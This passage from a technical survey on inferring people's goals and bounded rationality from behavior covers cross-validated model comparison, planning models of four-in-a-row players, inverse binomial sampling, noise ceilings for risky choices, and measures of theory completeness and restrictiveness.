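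To predict a new person, a model needs a distribution of weights across the population. If φ describes that distribution and w_g is the new person's set of weights, the probability of the person's clicks is

$$p(y_g\mid\phi)=\int p(y_g\mid w_g,\phi)\,p(w_g\mid\phi)\,dw_g$$

averaged over the values of φ that the other people's data support. Felso fitted each person separately and did not estimate such a distribution, so leaving a person out would test little more than the grid's arbitrary range.

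Vehtari and Bockting note that importance sampling often fails when a whole group of observations is left out. The draws from the full fit contain weights already fitted to the left-out person's clicks, whereas the prediction has to allow for anyone in the population. Computing the integral above before applying PSIS makes the estimates more accurate. The alternative is to divide people into a manageable number of groups and refit the model with each group left out. Nicholas, Daw and colleagues (2022) did this in *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory* with 254 people who chose between cards. They used 20 groups, predicted each from the rest, and reported standard errors with the scores.

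### The standard error of a score difference

Two models scored on the same data have a difference d_i for each piece of data, namely the first model's log score minus the second's. Vehtari and colleagues estimate the standard error of the total difference over n pieces as

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{n\,\operatorname{Var}(d_i)}$$

Pairing the scores cancels the unpredictability that both models face.

The standard error also depends on whether the unit is the choice or the person. Suppose 100 people make 80 choices each. Adding a depth cost raises the score by an average of 0.05 per choice for half of them and lowers it by an average of 0.04 for the rest, and each person's differences vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total difference is 40 log units in favor of the depth cost. Its standard error is about 10 if we treat the 8,000 choices as independent, but about 37 if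 we add up each person's choices first. A claim about people in general needs the larger standard error, because another 100 people might include more for whom the depth cost makes predictions worse.

In the radon study, adding the local soil's uranium level improved the LOO score by 10.2, with a standard error of 5.1. With that standard error, a difference of three or four would have been well within the noise. The pointwise differences can also show which observations account for a model's better score. When Vehtari and colleagues compared two models of whether Bangladeshi households would switch to a safer well, one model's score was better by 16.4, with a standard error of 4.4. The difference came mainly from 10 to 15 households that had high arsenic levels but did not want to switch.

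*Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) identifies three situations in which the standard error may be badly wrong: the models make similar predictions, the data contain outliers that neither model can accommodate, or there are few observations. Models that differ by one cost feature often make similar predictions, so a lead of a few units is weak evidence even if its standard error looks small. Choosing among many models also inflates the best score, as with the types of teacher. By the same calculation, the best of 33 equally good models would score about two standard deviations too high on average. Vehtari and colleagues advise against using LOO or WAIC to pick one model from a large number.

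Felso's leads are much larger than a few units, but the dissertation gives no standard errors for them. The lead of 156 would be at least two standard errors from zero if the per-person differences had a standard deviation below about 7 log units. For the lead of 31, the limit is about 2. Listing the 122 differences would show whether the lead is widespread or comes from a few unusual people.

### When depth and distance swap weights

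Outer nodes are deeper in the web and also farther from the start on the screen. If distance were exactly proportional to depth, at one unit per level, the combined cost of a first click at depth d would be

$$w_{\text{depth}}\,d+w_{\text{dist}}\,d=(w_{\text{depth}}+w_{\text{dist}})\,d$$

First clicks would then determine only the sum of the two weights. For example, a depth weight of 3 with no distance cost would predict the same first clicks as a distance weight of 3 with no depth cost.

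Later clicks can separate the effects of distance and depth, because distance is measured from the previous click. A move from one outer node to its neighbor is short, even though the second node is as deep as the first. People who make only one click per trial provide almost no such evidence. Felso acknowledges the overlap and suggests changing the layout of the web or letting people reveal payoffs by voice, which would remove the mouse movements.

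Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can report the uncertainty using *model averaging*, which weights each model by its marginal likelihood and combines their estimates. If a depth-only model's log marginal likelihood were 0.2 higher than a distance-only model's, the weights would be 55% and 45%. The combined posterior would then put a 45% probability on a depth weight of zero, a possibility that selecting only the depth-only model would hide.

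*Stacking* instead chooses model weights a_k, which add up to 1, to make the combined prediction as good as possible:

$$\max_a\sum_i\log\sum_k a_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$$

Stacking weights are useful for prediction, but they are not probabilities that the models are true. If two models make nearly the same predictions, stacking may give all the weight to one of them because including the other would not improve the combined prediction.

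Felso tried a form of model averaging but not stacking. On simulated data, Felso compared the weights from the full model, each person's best model, and an average over all the models. No method recovered the true weights significantly better than the others. The average combined only the best-fitting values, so it didn't show how much the models disagreed. When Felso simulated people from the full model and fitted the same model to them, the correlation between true and estimated weights ranged from 0.54 for effort to 0.88 for distance.

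### Raising the cost of planning

Felso also tested the inferred weights by making planning more costly. After each click, 335 people had to wait while their "node inspector" recharged. Depending on the group, the wait was 2, 5 or 10 seconds, plus 0, 2, 5 or 10 seconds per level of depth. Everyone first played 15 trials without delays, then 15 with them, so that the two could be compared.

With delays, people made 1.7 clicks per trial, compared with 3.6 without, and the share of clicks on outer nodes fell from 75% to 57%. The average depth weight rose from 1.07 to 1.61 and the effort weight from 1.78 to 4.01, as expected. But the distance weight also rose, although the delays did not depend on distance, as would be expected if correlated features take over part of each other's weight.

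The size of the imposed cost was much harder to recover. Longer fixed delays did not reliably lead to fewer clicks, and the inferred weights explained none of the variation in those delays. For the delay per level, the inferred depth weights explained about 2% of the variation, and all the weights and noise levels together explained 13%. In cross-validation, the typical error in predicting the delay per level was 3.97 seconds, which is no better than the error of about 3.8 seconds from always guessing the average, if the four groups were equally large.

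Felso reports a better result for the simpler task of classifying each person's delay per level as high or low. Balanced accuracy was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the dissertation's abstract overstates the result when it describes reliable recovery of the depth weight for around 70% of people. Perfect recovery was never possible, though, because the experiment imposed costs in seconds, the model measures them in dollars, and people differ in how much they mind waiting.

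In the later study of 710 people, Felso checked the weights against questionnaires. The weights did not significantly improve predictions of how much people said they plan, how much they consider the future, or their psychiatric symptoms, once the analysis accounted for age, gender and scores on a short intelligence test. The study was large enough to have a 97% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. Felso notes that nobody has yet tested whether a person's weights stay the same from one day to the next.

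## A board game: comparing bounded planners with softmax players

Felso knew how much money was at stake in each trial but had to infer how much people disliked planning. In a board game, researchers can take the goal as given, because nearly everyone plays to win. If two models share that goal and one predicts a player's moves better, the difference comes from the rationality model. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to compare about 20 models of people playing four-in-a-row. Models that look several moves ahead were among the best predictors, but looking ahead improved the predictions much less than including the right board patterns did.

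### Why softmax over the correct values fails

Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, but a computer can work out the result of perfect play from almost any position that people reach. A softmax model of the players could therefore use the correct value of every move.

The correct value of a move can only be a win, a draw or a loss, so softmax gives all drawing moves the same probability, even though people favor squares near the center and near other pieces. It also gives all losing moves the same probability. Suppose one move lets the opponent win immediately, while another lets the opponent force a win five moves later. Softmax makes both mistakes equally likely, although people notice an immediate threat far more easily. A bounded planner with a short horizon avoids the immediate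 loss but may miss the distant one.

Van Opheusden and colleagues tested a related model on 40 people who chose between two moves in difficult positions. An "oracle" that always picks the objectively better move, and guesses if the moves are equally good, matched about 55% of their choices. The planner fitted to each person's earlier games matched 58.6%.

### How the simulated player picks a move

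The fitted planner works as follows:

1. **Lapse.** With a small probability λ, the player puts a piece on a random empty square.
2. **Overlook patterns.** Otherwise, the player fails to notice some of the patterns on the board. Each pattern in each location drops out with probability δ and stays invisible for the whole move.
3. **Evaluate positions.** The player scores a position by the patterns in it:

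$$V(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\big(n_i^{\text{own}}-n_i^{\text{opponent}}\big)+\varepsilon$$

Four of the n's count patterns: two adjacent pieces, two separated pieces, three in a row and four in a row. The fifth measures how close the pieces are to the center. The noise ε comes from a normal distribution.

4. **Search.** The player evaluates the position after each legal move and prunes any move that scores more than θ below the best one. The player then explores the most promising line further, assuming that the opponent will pick the strongest reply.
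5. **Stop.** After each round of search, the player stops with probability γ and makes the move that now looks best. The search also ends if the player has worked out the result for certain.

Suppose two moves score 2.3 and 1.8. The player explores the 2.3 move and finds a reply that reduces its value to 0.3. The 1.8 move now has the highest value, so the player explores it next.

The player prunes moves before checking whether any of them wins. If step 2 hides a four-in-a-row, the player may prune the winning move and never look at it again, which is how the model produces blunders.

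The model has ten parameters: λ, δ, θ, γ, the five weights, and a factor that makes patterns count differently for the player whose turn it is. As with softmax choice, behavior can't determine the noise scale separately, so van Opheusden and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of ε at 1.

The weighted sum here represents a player's rough guess about who is winning, although it looks like the rewards in earlier sections. An observer who didn't know the rules could easily conclude that the player values rows of three for their own sake.

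If γ is 1, the player stops after evaluating the legal moves and picks the one with the highest noisy score. Apart from lapses and overlooked patterns, this is almost the same as a softmax player that doesn't plan, except that the noise is normal instead of Gumbel. Comparing this version with the full model therefore tests whether including planning helps predict people's moves.

### Inverse binomial sampling

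Researchers have no practical formula for the probability that this planner would choose a given human move, because they would have to average over every combination of overlooked patterns, noise values and search lengths. They can only simulate the planner and see which moves it makes.

The obvious way to estimate the log-likelihood of a human move is to run the planner, say, ten times and take the logarithm of the share of runs that match the move. If no run matches, the result is minus infinity. Adding one imaginary matching run avoids this but makes bad predictions look much better than they are.

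In *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) instead repeat the simulation until it matches the human move. If the first match comes on run K, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\log p}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac1k$$

A match on the first run gives 0, on the second −1, on the third −1.5 and on the fourth −1.83. These estimates are right on average. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k runs all miss, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the expected estimate is

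$$-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}=\log p$$

The choice of method can change which model scores better. Suppose model A assigns a probability of 10% to every human move, while model B assigns 50% to half of the moves and 1% to the other half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True average log probability | −2.30 | −2.65 |
| Ten runs plus an imaginary match, on average | −1.82 | −1.49 |
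| Inverse binomial sampling, on average | −2.30 | −2.65 |
| Runs needed per move, on average | 10 | 51 |

Model A is better, but the ten-run method ranks model B first because ten runs can barely distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 5%. Inverse binomial sampling avoids this error by using more runs for moves that are unlikely under a model. It would never finish if a model assigned zero probability to a move the human played, but the lapses in step 1 rule this out.

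The estimates are noisy, but their variance is at most π²/6 (about 1.64), however small p is. With one estimate per move, the average over a typical participant's 137 moves could have a standard error of up to 0.11. Many models of four-in-a-row differ by less than that, so comparing them requires repeated estimates or many participants. Fitting is also slow, and one model took about an hour per participant on 20 processor cores.

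### Held-out scores with parts removed

Van Opheusden and colleagues scored the models by fivefold cross-validation, predicting each fifth of a participant's moves from the other four. In games between 40 participants, the main model's top prediction was right for 40.8% of moves. With 25 empty squares, a random guess would be right 4% of the time.

The table gives average scores for the laboratory experiments, as reported in *Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning* (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work.

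| Model | Log probability per move |
|---|---|
| Main model | −1.95 |
| Same search depth on every line | −1.94 |
| Fixed number of search rounds | −1.95 |
| No search beyond the player's own move | −1.98 |
| No overlooked patterns | −2.00 |
| No pruning | −2.00 |
| Objectively best pattern weights | −2.01 |
| No noise in the evaluations | −2.06 |
| No three-in-a-row pattern | −2.21 |

Removing search lowers the score by 0.03, while removing the three-in-a-row pattern lowers it by 0.26. The main model predicts slightly better with no search than with search and no pruning, so looking ahead improves its predictions only if the simulated player ignores weak moves, as people do.

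The average understates what search contributes, because players with and without search choose similar moves in most positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues looked for positions where the two differ most and found ones with several reasonable moves that only calculation could separate. In one of them, the move that looks best without search loses, while the main model's choice leads to a draw through a forced sequence of ten moves. A gap of 0.03 per move also adds up to about 4 log units over a participant's 137 moves.

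A model that searches every line to the same depth predicted people's moves as well as one that follows the most promising line. The two imply very different thought processes, so the scores don't show which kind of search people use. Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing out simulated games from it, did poorly.

The model also passed something close to a posterior predictive check. Van Opheusden and colleagues simulated moves in the positions people had faced and compared the simulated and real moves on nine statistics, such as the distance to the center and how often a move blocks a threat. As the board filled up, the statistics for the simulated moves matched those for the real ones almost exactly. In another test, 30 people watched short stretches of play and judged whether the players were human or simulated, and they were right only 55.4% of the time.

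### What changed with practice

Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess, rose by about 90 points. A player who gains that much would score about 63% against their former self.

Van Opheusden and colleagues refitted the model for each session and reduced its ten parameters to three measures. *Planning depth* is the length of the best line the search finds, averaged over 5,482 positions from real games. The *feature drop rate* is δ. *Heuristic quality* is the correlation between a player's evaluations and the results under perfect play.

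Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and the feature drop rate fell from about 21% to 16% over the five sessions, while heuristic quality declined slightly. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features, and they estimate that worse evaluations lost about 7. Participants also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so the deeper planning didn't come from taking more time.

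Data from 1,000 users of a phone version of the game showed the same two changes over their first 100 games. The users' heuristic quality also improved, perhaps because it started lower than in the laboratory.

To test the depth measure, van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 other people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth increased with the time limit (p = 0.019), as it should if it measures how much people calculate. But their playing strength did not improve. In the model, this is because the feature drop rate was also higher at longer time limits. Based on the effects estimated in the practice experiment, going from 5 to 20 seconds would add about 21 Elo points through deeper planning and subtract about 34 through overlooked patterns. The result supports the depth measure, but it raises doubts about the drop rate because it is odd that people would overlook more when they have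 more time.

### Neural networks as a reference

Researchers need a noise ceiling to interpret a score of −1.95. Studies of gambles estimate one from repeated choices, but most four-in-a-row positions after the opening occur only once. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) instead estimated the ceiling with neural networks. They trained direct behavior models, which take the board as input and output a probability for each square, on 90% of 10.9 million games from the phone app. They made the networks larger until the score on held-out games stopped improving.

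| | Log probability per move | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | −2.17 | 34.9% |
| Largest network | −1.87 | 41.7% |

The best possible score must be at least as high as the network's, so the planner falls short of it by at least 0.30, ten times as much as search contributed in the laboratory. The planner was also further from the phone users than the network was on the nine statistics.

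However, Kuperwajs and colleagues fitted one set of planner parameters to all 1.2 million users, which describes a single kind of player, while a network can reproduce a mixture of many kinds. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences between users instead of something missing from the planner. The network isn't given the player's identity either, so a model that also used each person's past games might predict even better.

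The network was also useful for finding the planner's mistakes. The planner's top prediction was wrong in about 2.7 million held-out positions, but many of those moves were human errors that no model could have predicted. Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore ranked positions by the KL divergence between the network's and the planner's probabilities. They inspected the largest disagreements and found three patterns:

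- Users often open in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason.
- Users usually block an immediate threat, but the planner often misses it. It scores attacking moves elsewhere so highly that it prunes the block before considering it.
- Users sometimes build or block rows that have no room to become four.

Adding a preference for corner openings improved the held-out score slightly. Adding a weight for immediate threats brought the total improvement to 0.031, about a tenth of the gap. Adding a weight for the blocked rows did not improve the score further.

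The corner openings show that even in a game, people don't choose every move to win. The missed blocks matter more for interpreting the planner. They came from pruning in the search, but Kuperwajs and colleagues fixed them by changing how the planner evaluates positions. The better score doesn't show that people evaluate threats this way, since a different pruning rule might have improved the score as much.

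### Subgoals and limited thinking time

In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) tested a different limit on planning. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. Someone looking for a page on a Scottish poet might first head for "United Kingdom" and work out the rest from there. Cundy and Filan's simulated player uses softmax to choose between single links and *options*, which are plans to reach a well-known page. The data contain only the clicks, so the likelihood sums the probabilities of every way to divide a path into options and single clicks.

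They fitted the model to half of the games. The best version had about 150 options, and adding options roughly halved the negative log-likelihood. Without options, changing the rationality coefficient made almost no difference. On the other half, they used the player's first few clicks to guess which of two pages, equally far from the player's current page, was the target. The model with options was right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for ordinary softmax planning. An earlier model with hand-crafted features, many about the text of the pages, did better than both.

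The options led to the pages that players had visited most in the training games, so they also gave the model information about which pages are popular. Cundy and Filan did not test a model of a player who has no subgoals but likes popular pages. That model might predict the clicks equally well, in which case the improvement would come from a better value function instead of hierarchical planning.

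They also simulated taxi drivers who took familiar but roundabout routes. Inference that assumed ordinary softmax planning gave a wrong reward more probability as the number of trips grew, because it treated the detours as evidence of what the drivers liked. Inference using the model with options continued to favor the true reward.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, let the amount of thinking vary. Their models run a step-by-step planning algorithm and stop it after b steps, where b is the person's unknown *inference budget*. If π_b is the choice rule after b steps, the probability of an action given a goal g is

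$$p(a\mid s,g)=\sum_b p(b)\,\pi_b(a\mid s,g)$$

Jacob and colleagues estimate the budgets and the goals together. They tested the approach on people's navigation routes, the intended meanings of their words, and their chess moves. It matched or outperformed softmax models in all three. The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill and with the difficulty of the task, which suggests that they measure something real. But strong chess players also evaluate positions better, and if a model assumes that everyone evaluates positions the same way, that advantage could inflate their inferred budgets.

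### Planning depth or a better value function?

In four-in-a-row, too, different kinds of players can choose the same move. Suppose a move creates two rows of three, so the opponent can block only one. A player who looks three moves ahead (the move, the block and the win) will find it, and so will a player who never looks ahead but has learned to value such double threats.

However deeply one player searches, a player without search makes exactly the same moves if its value function gives each position the value that the search would. Moves alone therefore can't identify planning depth when the value function is unrestricted, just as Zurcher's replacements couldn't identify his discount factor when the cost curve was unrestricted. Researchers can measure depth in four-in-a-row only because the model evaluates positions by five simple features.

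The estimated correlation between planning depth and playing strength depends on the choice of features and related assumptions. It was 0.61 in the main model. It fell to 0.39 when van Opheusden and colleagues added a feature for certain three-piece patterns, and to 0.24 when they let players overlook some types of pattern more often than others. Both changes left the score at −1.95, so predictive accuracy is no basis for preferring one version. The correlation was positive in every version they tested, so stronger players probably do plan deeper, but the size of the correlation is uncertain.

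The planning depth is even less certain. The model estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead, more than players report. It stops searching at a random point, so it often continues after its choice has settled. The estimated depth is lower if the model instead stops once its preferred move has stayed the same for a while, but the players' moves can't show how long that should be.

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes tree search as now the main framework for modeling human planning. Newer studies face the same difficulty. For example, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) compares a shallow "Intuitive Gamer" with an "Expert Gamer" based on the four-in-a-row planner, which searches about five moves deep. The expert model also has a more sophisticated value function, so comparing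 these two models alone can't show whether depth or evaluation makes the difference.

Problems with a known minimum depth provide a better test. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) fitted planners of depth 1 to 8 to people collecting gems. In each group of problems, the best-fitting planner was most often the one with exactly the depth needed to solve them. If people adjust their planning to the problem like this, a single depth per person is only an average over the problems that person faced.

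Data other than moves can also help. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the planner to moves only, then used the length of its search to predict how long people took over each move, with a correlation of 0.35. They also tracked the eyes of ten players and found that they looked at the squares in the planner's search, including those up to seven moves ahead. A player who only recognizes patterns might look at many of the same squares, but would have less reason to take longer when the search is long.

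## Choices between gambles: how predictable people are

A noise ceiling is easier to estimate for gambles than for four-in-a-row, because researchers can offer a person the same gamble twice and check whether the choices match. In studies of gambles, the better models predict choices better mainly because of how they treat probabilities and comparisons between options. The shape of a single fixed utility function contributes little to their advantage.

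### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Participants chose between two gambles, such as a sure $20 and a 50% chance of $45, and received a payment based on one of their choices, picked at random. The analysis used 9,831 choice problems from the resulting data set, choices13k, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. For each problem, a model predicts the share of choices that go to gamble A.

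Most of the classic models apply softmax choice to a value V for each gamble:

$$V(A)=\sum_i u(x_i)\,w(p_i)$$

Here x is a payoff and p is its probability. The utility function u measures how much each payoff is worth to the person, so it serves as the reward. The weighting function w represents how people might treat, say, a 5% chance as if it were 10%. Expected utility theory sets w(p) = p, and prospect theory allows both u and w to be nonlinear.

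Theorists usually pick a formula for each curve. Peterson and colleagues instead let neural networks learn the curves from about 9,000 problems. They then tested the models on the remaining 1,000 or so and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

| Model | What it can learn | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
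| Expected utility | One utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | One utility curve and one weighting curve | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, mixed according to both gambles | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Any function of the two gambles | 84.8% |

Their main measure was the squared error between predicted and observed shares. Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer reduced this error the most. Letting payoffs and probabilities combine freely within a gamble also reduced it, and by more than switching from expected utility to prospect theory did.

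The ranking depends on the amount of data. With only as many problems as earlier experiments had, models designed by people tended to beat the flexible networks. Cumulative prospect theory, the standard modern version, beat the original theory with few problems and fell slightly behind it with many. It can't assign a higher value to a gamble that is worse in every respect, and this restriction probably helps only when data are scarce. None of 21 other published theories did better than prospect theory.

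The mixture of theories came from studying where the simpler models failed. The largest errors involved dominated gambles, whose outcomes are all worse than the alternative's, and choices between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble. The mixture model gives every dominated gamble the same learned probability of being chosen. For other problems, it blends a symmetric utility curve with a loss-averse one, in which losses count for more than equal gains. It blends two weighting curves in the same way.

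This makes the reward harder to interpret. If the utility of $20 depends on what else is on offer, no single curve describes what money is worth to the person. Peterson and colleagues based the model on the hypothesis that people switch strategies between problems, which attributes the variation to the rationality model. The model would make the same predictions if the variation were attributed instead to people's wants changing with the alternatives.

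The 84.8% accuracy is for predicting the majority choice on each problem, so it isn't directly comparable with a noise ceiling for single choices. The best achievable accuracy is still below 100%, because if 55% of people prefer gamble A and 15 of them answer, most of the 15 will choose B about 35% of the time. Peterson and colleagues use the unconstrained network's performance to estimate the best achievable performance, as Kuperwajs and colleagues did for the board game.

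### From repeated answers to a noise ceiling

Repeated answers give an estimate of the limit without any network. Suppose a person facing a certain problem picks one option with probability p, independently each time. The best prediction is always the favorite option, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The best expected log score is minus the entropy:

$$p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Researchers can't see p, but they can see how often two answers to the same problem agree. Both answers are the first option with probability p² and the other option with probability (1 − p)², so the agreement rate is

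$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \max(p,1-p)=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If people repeat their answers 80% of the time and every problem has the same p, then p is 0.887. The accuracy ceiling is then 88.7% and the entropy is 0.352.

But problems differ, and the same 80% can come from very different mixtures:

| | All problems alike | Half certain, half with 60% agreement | 60% certain, 40% coin flips |
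|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy ceiling | 88.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Best log score | −0.352 | −0.295 | −0.277 |

The ceiling therefore depends on more than the agreement rate. The left and right columns show the extremes, and any other mixture with 80% agreement falls between them.

The best log score improves from left to right even though the accuracy ceiling gets worse. Coin-flip choices cause more wrong guesses, but a good model gives each option a probability of 50%, so the log loss on each wrong guess is only 0.69. When all problems are alike, wrong guesses are rarer, but the log loss on each is 2.18 because the model gave the observed answer a probability of only 11%.

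A third answer to each problem doesn't help tell the mixtures apart, because the chance that all three answers match is (3a − 1)/2, or 70%, in every column. With four answers, the chance that all match is 62% in the left column, 64% in the middle and 65% on the right. Separating the left and middle columns by two standard errors would take about 2,400 sets of four answers.

### Few repeats, memory and learning

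Skipping this algebra and treating the observed majority as the true p makes people look too predictable when there are few repeats. Someone who answers a problem twice has an observed majority of 100% if the answers agree and 50% if they don't. At 80% agreement, the average is 90%, which is above every ceiling in the table.

More repeats shrink the bias slowly. If a person faces the same choice five times and decides by coin flip each time, their more frequent choice will account for 69% of the five on average, so the apparent accuracy ceiling is 69% when the true one is 50%. The entropy computed from the observed shares averages 0.58 nats, while the true value is 0.69. A common correction adds 1/(2n) for n repeats, which raises the average to 0.68.

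Predicting one answer from another instead underestimates the ceiling. If we guess that people will repeat their previous answer, we are right 80% of the time, so the true ceiling is at least 80%. Reporting both estimates gives a range, here 80% to 90%.

All these calculations assume that the answers are independent. Memory breaks this assumption and makes people look more consistent. Suppose someone picks gamble A 70% of the time, but in 30% of cases remembers their first answer and repeats it on the second showing. Agreement rises from 58% to 71%, and the formula then gives a ceiling of 82%, even though a model given only the two gambles still can't be right more than 70% of the time.

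Learning, by contrast, can make the formula's ceiling too low. Suppose a person chooses A 50% of the time at the first showing and, after seeing some results, 90% of the time at the second. The two answers agree 50% of the time, so the formula gives a ceiling of 50%. A model given the showing number as an input could reach an average accuracy of 70%.

Experimenters can reduce the influence of memory by putting many other problems between repeats and swapping the positions of the gambles on the screen. They can also compare agreement after short and long gaps. Lower agreement after long gaps could mean that people have forgotten their earlier answers or that their preferences have changed.

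### One person's ceiling and a population's

Suppose half the participants always choose gamble A and the other half always choose B. A model given only the two gambles can predict at most 50% of the choices correctly, but if it is also given the participant's identity or earlier answer, it can predict every choice.

The two kinds of agreement measure the difference. Let p vary across people, with average p̄. Two answers from the same person agree more often than answers from two random people, and the gap is

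$$\mathbb{E}\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]-\big[\bar p^{\,2}+(1-\bar p)^2\big]=2\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

If 70% of all choices on a problem go to A, two random people agree 58% of the time. If the same person makes the same choice 80% of the time when given the problem again, then p, each person's probability of choosing A, has a variance of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.33 across people. The accuracy ceiling is 70% for a model of people in general, but between 80% and 88.7% for a model of each individual. A model of individuals could therefore score above the population's ceiling.

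Peterson and colleagues also adjusted their mixture model to each participant and measured its squared error on decisions left out of the fitting. The average was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best version of prospect theory with a standard formula. How good these errors are depends on how many times each choice was repeated. If a person picks an option with probability p, the lowest possible error in predicting how often they pick it over k repeats is p(1 − p)/k. With single choices, even a perfect model would reach 0.058 only if people picked their favorite about 94% of the time. With five repeats, the lowest possible error would be 0.05 even for someone choosing between two options at random.

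Scores are even harder to interpret without a ceiling or a rival model for comparison. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted reward functions to the choices of 23 students who pumped up a virtual balloon for points and lost the points if it burst. The average log-likelihood on test data was −0.89 for the more daring students and −1.40 for the cautious ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the daring students' reward functions may be more representative, but those students may instead have been more consistent.

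The scale of these scores is also puzzling. Liu and colleagues describe them as averages per trial, and the students pumped an average of 29 times per trial. The score for all students together, −1.36, would then mean that the model typically gave a whole sequence of pumps a probability of about 26%, which would be remarkably good. If the scores were instead averages per choice, they would all be worse than the −0.69 that a coin flip would get. Reporting the score of a simple baseline would have made the scale clear.

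### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turn a raw error into a percentage of what is achievable. They compare the model with a naive rule and with the best possible rule that uses the same features:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

E is the expected error on new data. Completeness is 0 for a model no better than the naive rule and 1 for a model that removes all the avoidable error.

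Fudenberg and colleagues applied this to 8,906 *certainty equivalents* from 179 students in Zurich. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount a person considers as good as a lottery. Everyone valued the same 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes. The naive rule predicts the lottery's expected value. To approximate the best rule, they used a lookup table that predicts the average answer other students gave for the same lottery.

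| Model | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes only 35% of the naive rule's error, but nearly all of the remaining error comes from students giving different answers to the same lottery, which no rule based on the prizes and probabilities could predict. A later version, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021), puts prospect theory's completeness at 92%.

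The lookup table works here because each lottery has about 178 answers. With only one or two answers per lottery, its averages would be so noisy that a good model could beat it, which would push completeness above 100%. With 160 answers per lottery in each training set, sampling noise adds only about 0.4 to the table's error.

Even a tiny improvement in prediction can be a substantial part of what is achievable. When people try to write down random coin flips, the results are almost as hard to predict as real flips. Guessing 50% for the next flip gives a squared error of 0.25, and the best-known model of people's mistakes lowers this by only 0.0008. Fudenberg and colleagues nevertheless found the model 14% complete, meaning that it achieves 14% of the possible reduction in error.

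Prospect theory's fitted utility function raises gains to the power 1.024 and losses to the power 0.975, so it is almost a straight line. A straight utility line with no probability weighting is just expected value, the naive rule. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from the weighting function, which treats a 5% chance as about 10% and a 90% chance as about 61%.

Whether this weighting reflects what people want is debatable. People show similar patterns when experimenters describe a sure payment piece by piece, as they would a lottery, with no risk involved. The weighting may therefore come largely from the difficulty of the calculation. If so, a machine acting for these people should use the true probabilities, even though a model with distorted probabilities predicts their choices much better.

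High completeness also depends on which features and lotteries are used. If researchers recorded each student's answers to other lotteries and used them to group similar students, the best possible error would fall. Prospect theory would then be less complete, even though its predictions hadn't changed. All the lotteries in the Zurich experiment had two outcomes, so the result may not hold for more complicated ones.

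### Restrictiveness

A model can also be complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure this by fitting the model to invented data:

1. Define the *eligible* rules, meaning the patterns of answers that sensible people might give. For lotteries, a certainty equivalent must lie between the lowest and highest prizes and must rise if a prize or the chance of the better prize rises.
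2. Draw an eligible rule f at random.
3. Fit the model to f as closely as possible, and record the remaining discrepancy d.
4. Repeat many times, and divide the average discrepancy by that of a baseline rule, here expected value.

In symbols, restrictiveness is

$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}_f\big[\min_\theta d(f_\theta,f)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_f\big[d(f_{\text{base}},f)\big]}$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. If r is 0, the model can reproduce every eligible rule. If r is 1, it fits invented data no better than the baseline does.

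An older measure, the share of possible data sets that a model can fit exactly, can be misleading. For example, suppose each possible data set is a point in a square, giving the average outcomes in two situations. One model allows only the half of the square where the second outcome is higher, and another allows every other cell of a fine checkerboard. Both fit half the data sets exactly, but the checkerboard model also comes close to fitting all the others. Fudenberg and colleagues put the checkerboard model's restrictiveness at about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the other model.

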